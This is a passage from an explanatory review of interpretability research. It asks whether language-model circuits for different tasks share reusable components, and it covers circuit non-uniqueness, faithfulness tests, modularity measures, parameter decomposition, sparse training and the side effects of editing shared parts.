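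Researchers would have less to work out if circuits reused the same roles. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model does 10,000 tasks, each with a circuit of 25 components. If no component ever played the same role twice, researchers would have 250,000 roles to work out. If all the circuits drew on the same 100 roles, they would have to work out only those 100 and how each task connects them. Without such reuse, the collection of circuits would be as hard to understand as the whole model, which is the worry Merullo and colleagues raised.

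Circuits for different tasks cannot all use separate attention heads. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, enough for only 13 separate circuits as large as its 29-head circuit for names. Some tasks must therefore share heads, but this makes the model easier to understand only if the shared heads play the same roles in different tasks.

### Do the researcher's tasks match the model's own divisions?

A language model learns to predict the next token, and its training doesn't label any predictions as "indirect object identification" (IOI). Researchers choose tasks partly because they can easily write clean and corrupted prompts for them, so the model's computation may be divided differently. For example, copy suppression is a single rule that helps the model with a proverb but hurts it on IOI.

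Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism that researchers starting from the usual tasks would not have found. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they split the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 simple pieces without specifying any tasks. One piece responds to verbs like "is" and, together with two others, makes the model attend to an earlier "it" or "there". This helps the model predict what comes next, because "it is" and "there is" tend to be followed by different kinds of text than "she is".

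Instead of dividing a network's computation into circuits by task, researchers can divide it by state. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses work from the 1990s on recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. The researchers grouped such a network's internal activity into a few states and described the network as a machine that moves from one state to another.

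One argument for using tasks is that researchers can probe a model with them without assuming it has a matching part for each, and can redraw them when the results don't fit. Kisako and colleagues found that the circuits for computing in digits and in words were nearly interchangeable, so it makes sense to treat these as one task. Rai and colleagues found that circuits for variants of IOI often failed on each other's prompts, which is a reason to split that task up. But redrawing tasks this way requires running the transfer tests, and it can't uncover an operation that none of the chosen tasks needs.

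### Several circuits can pass the same tests

Even for a single task, there may be no single right circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check the possible circuits one by one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each subnetwork on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. When they then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

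Starting from an algorithm also produced more than one explanation. The researchers took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons whose activations followed the same steps, even under interventions. Both algorithms fit perfectly, with 159 different mappings between steps and neurons. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a useless connection, but the two algorithms are conflicting explanations of how the network works.

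Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number of readings, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do many more tasks, so it's hard to say how serious the problem is for them.

Published circuits have a related problem. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote down what an ideal circuit should do and tested six circuits against it:

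- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** after removing the circuit, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
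|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from written programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in a Python description, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very strict, since a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail it. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were also significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% in the Greater-Than circuit without making either less faithful. Those edges would still count in a comparison with another task's circuit.

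A single overlap score between two tasks is less meaningful if each task has more than one valid circuit. If each has 85, there are 7,225 possible pairs, and a study that extracts one circuit per task measures the overlap of only one pair.

The circuit for a task may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the different circuits may be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. They found this for copying words of different frequencies. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorized pair, depending on a cue. In the six models where ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the tests found different circuits with different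 functions.

They recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the edges that recur in most runs. They also advise testing only the selected edges. In their experiments, keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's components, as many studies do, raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

This deals with circuits that have different edges but do the same thing. It doesn't help when one circuit has two conflicting interpretations, because researchers then need a new prompt or intervention for which the interpretations predict different results, as in the experiment on colors.

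### Skills can be spread out and depend on each other

If one skill builds on another, the two can't have fully separate circuits. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrated this dependence with small networks that judged whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a string was odd or even. Each of four simple tasks used a different set of four positions, and a compound task used all 16.

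Of 40 networks whose training data included the simple tasks, 27 learned the compound task, while none of the 40 trained only on the compound task learned it, even after two billion examples. The 27 networks probably succeeded because they first learned to evaluate each set of four and then combined the results.

This kind of dependence undermines the idea of separate circuits but supports that of reusable parts. A harder problem is that a skill may have no clear location. In another experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of these tasks, then deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore the first family's compound task with a little retraining. They could often partly restore the second family's compound task too, so the deletions hadn't removed it. The two skills were much more entangled in some networks than in others, depending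 on the random starting weights.

They saw something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, which they pruned to specialize in Python code. After moderate retraining, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting the parts that attribution rated least important for Python. The model apparently didn't have a set of "Python neurons" that this method could find.

This result may not generalize to narrow tasks. Predicting Python code requires a huge number of skills, whereas Li and Subramani found neurons that mattered much more for addition than for other tasks. Retraining can also repair the damage from a bad choice of neurons, which hides how much the choice mattered. The researchers acknowledge that their pruning method was simple.

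They also showed that further training can pull skills apart. They trained the small networks on the skill they wanted to keep and added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ · sum over all neurons of √(sum of the squares of the neuron's weights)

The square root favors shrinking some neurons' weights to zero over shrinking every neuron's weights a little. After this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the skill they wanted to keep, and they could no longer restore the other skill. So entanglement isn't inevitable, although this training changes the network rather than explaining the original.

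Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a model's general ability comes from a large collection of task-specific circuits or from a single unified algorithm. The evidence on mover heads and induction heads suggests a possibility in between, that a model has a limited set of routines and combines them in different ways for many tasks.

### What would make a model modular?

People often call a system modular when it has separable parts, but they can mean different things by this. One definition concerns connections: a modular network has many connections within its parts and few between them. A common score for this is

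Q = sum over all parts of [*L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²]

where *m* is the number of connections in the network, *L* is the number inside the part, and *d* is the number of connection ends that belong to the part. The squared term is the share of connections that would fall inside the part by chance. If a network has 100 connections, with 45 inside each of two parts and 10 between them, then Q = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A score of 0 means no more internal connections than chance would produce.

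This score isn't useful for an unprocessed transformer, because every component has an edge to every later one. Researchers would first have to drop the edges with little influence, and the result would depend on how they measure influence. The structures they have found so far, such as the MLP backbone in the ten-task study by Hanna and colleagues, don't look like separate clusters.

By the other definition, the parts for tasks A and B are independent if removing A's part ruins A but not B, and removing B's part ruins B but not A. Li and Subramani's component circuits mostly fail this test. Their neuron circuits do much better but are at best incomplete modules, because so few of the neurons recur from prompt to prompt.

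Requiring that each part can be removed without affecting other tasks is also a demanding standard. If echoing a string includes copying it, removing the copying part should ruin both tasks, while removing the rest of the echo circuit should ruin only echoing. The parts would fail the test even though their arrangement is easy to understand. For a system built from reusable routines, asking which tasks each removal damages is more informative.

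Bushnaq and colleagues use a looser definition, in which a network is modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. These parts don't have to match anyone's list of tasks. A model could therefore be highly modular without having one module per task.

### Other ways to divide the model

Several alternatives keep the idea of explaining a model through its parts but give up the idea of a separate circuit for each task:

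| Approach | Basic parts | What it means for two tasks to share something | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common core plus additions | Components and edges | Both tasks need the core | The core depends on which tasks are compared |
| Attribution graphs | Features or neurons active on one prompt | The same features recur in many graphs | Each graph covers only one prompt |
| Parameter decomposition | Simple pieces of the weights | Both tasks need the same pieces | The evidence comes from small models or single weight matrices |
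| Training for sparsity | The connections that survive training | The same connections serve both tasks | The explanation applies to a new or altered model |

The smallest change to the usual approach of listing a whole circuit for every task is to describe a common core once, then list the extra components each task needs. This suits the copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose shared core accounted for nearly all of their performance. It suits unrelated tasks less well. If the core includes only components that belong to every circuit, it can shrink but not grow as researchers add tasks, and it leaves out components that only half of the tasks share.

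An attribution graph shows how strongly the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer. Researchers can make graphs for several prompts and then look for recurring features, without assuming that all the prompts in a task use the same mechanism. Anthropic did this with prompts asking for opposites in three languages.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain that even for one prompt, a graph records how much one node influenced another but not the rule connecting them, so nobody can compute the model's answer from the graph alone. The influence might also differ on another prompt. A set of graphs can therefore show that two tasks use the same feature without showing that the feature has the same effect in both.

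**Parameter decomposition.** Two papers from 2025, one by Braun and colleagues and one by Bushnaq and colleagues, developed this approach mainly on toy models. It divides up the weights themselves. Each weight matrix *W* becomes a sum of simple pieces:

*W* ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece, called a subcomponent, reads the input along one direction (v) and writes its output along another (u). Training optimizes the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any token. The others must be removable in any combination, not just all at once. Without this rule, training could produce a special piece for every training example, and the pieces would be useless for understanding the model.

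In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Processing a token required an average of 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces, or about 2%. Most attention pieces span several heads. For example, one pair of pieces, each needed on over 96% of tokens, makes several heads in a layer attend to recent tokens, so counting shared heads would treat this one mechanism as several.

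In two of their examples, the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" and ">" after "< u , v". Both graphs include the same piece in the last attention layer, which the model needs on almost every token and which helps it attend to the previous token. The two predictions share this way of moving information but use more specialized pieces for its content. An important upstream piece in the "her" graph responds to female names and words about women, among other things, while the bracket graph has pieces that respond mainly to opening angle brackets.

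These graphs are also much larger than the usual circuits. The graph for "her" has 150 pieces. For the bracket, the researchers found a graph of just 14 pieces that predicted ">" correctly when the other pieces were off, but it failed completely when they left on the most harmful combination of other pieces they could find. They suspect that many published circuits look too simple because researchers test them against only one way of disabling the rest of the model.

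Their own decomposition only partly passes this test. It held up fairly well against 20 steps of such a search but collapsed after 160. When the model ran on only the pieces rated important, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after roughly 8–12% of its training, so the pieces leave out a good deal of what the model does.

Scaling up is also difficult. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied a related method to models as large as Qwen-3-8B, but evaluated it on only one weight matrix per model. They note that a weight matrix can usually be split in many ways, which raises the problem of multiple explanations again. They address this by tying each piece to a feature in the model's activations.

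In a test on Gemma-2-2B, a language model looked at five examples, four from one piece and one from another, and tried to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time with pieces from the newer method and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with pieces from the earlier one. The newer method also found pieces inside known IOI heads that match those heads' roles, such as detecting a repeated name. This supports the original circuit while describing it in finer units.

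Researchers can also train models to have simpler circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to be zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and removing a circuit's nodes severely impaired the model's performance on that task. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. Overlap between smaller circuits is also easier to interpret, because less of it would arise by chance.

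A sparse model may not work like the ordinary models people use. Gao and colleagues partly address this objection by training a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that convert its activations to those of an existing dense model and back.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from existing models instead. They gave every attention link between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed, then trained the model to

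minimize the expected number of open links, subject to prediction loss ≤ a chosen limit

GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. The models evidently didn't need many of their original links, which could help explain why different searches find different circuits.

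But smaller circuits aren't necessarily more separate. A penalty on connections could even lead a model to reuse the ones it has. Testing this would require comparing the circuits of many tasks before and after the training.

### Editing a shared part

Sharing matters in practice because methods for editing a model's knowledge or making it safer often assume that researchers can change one behavior without disturbing the rest. Li and Subramani question this assumption. Editing or removing a component that serves several tasks can change all of them. Smaller units reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one piece of their model so that it would complete emoticons with a surprised face. They chose a behavior that relies on a few pieces that do little else, yet the edit still changed predictions elsewhere. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same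 change with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning did better on text near the emoticons but not on text in general. Knowing the circuit was therefore most useful when there was little training data. Whatever the method, the safest course is to test an edit on a wide range of other tasks, especially those known to use the same part.
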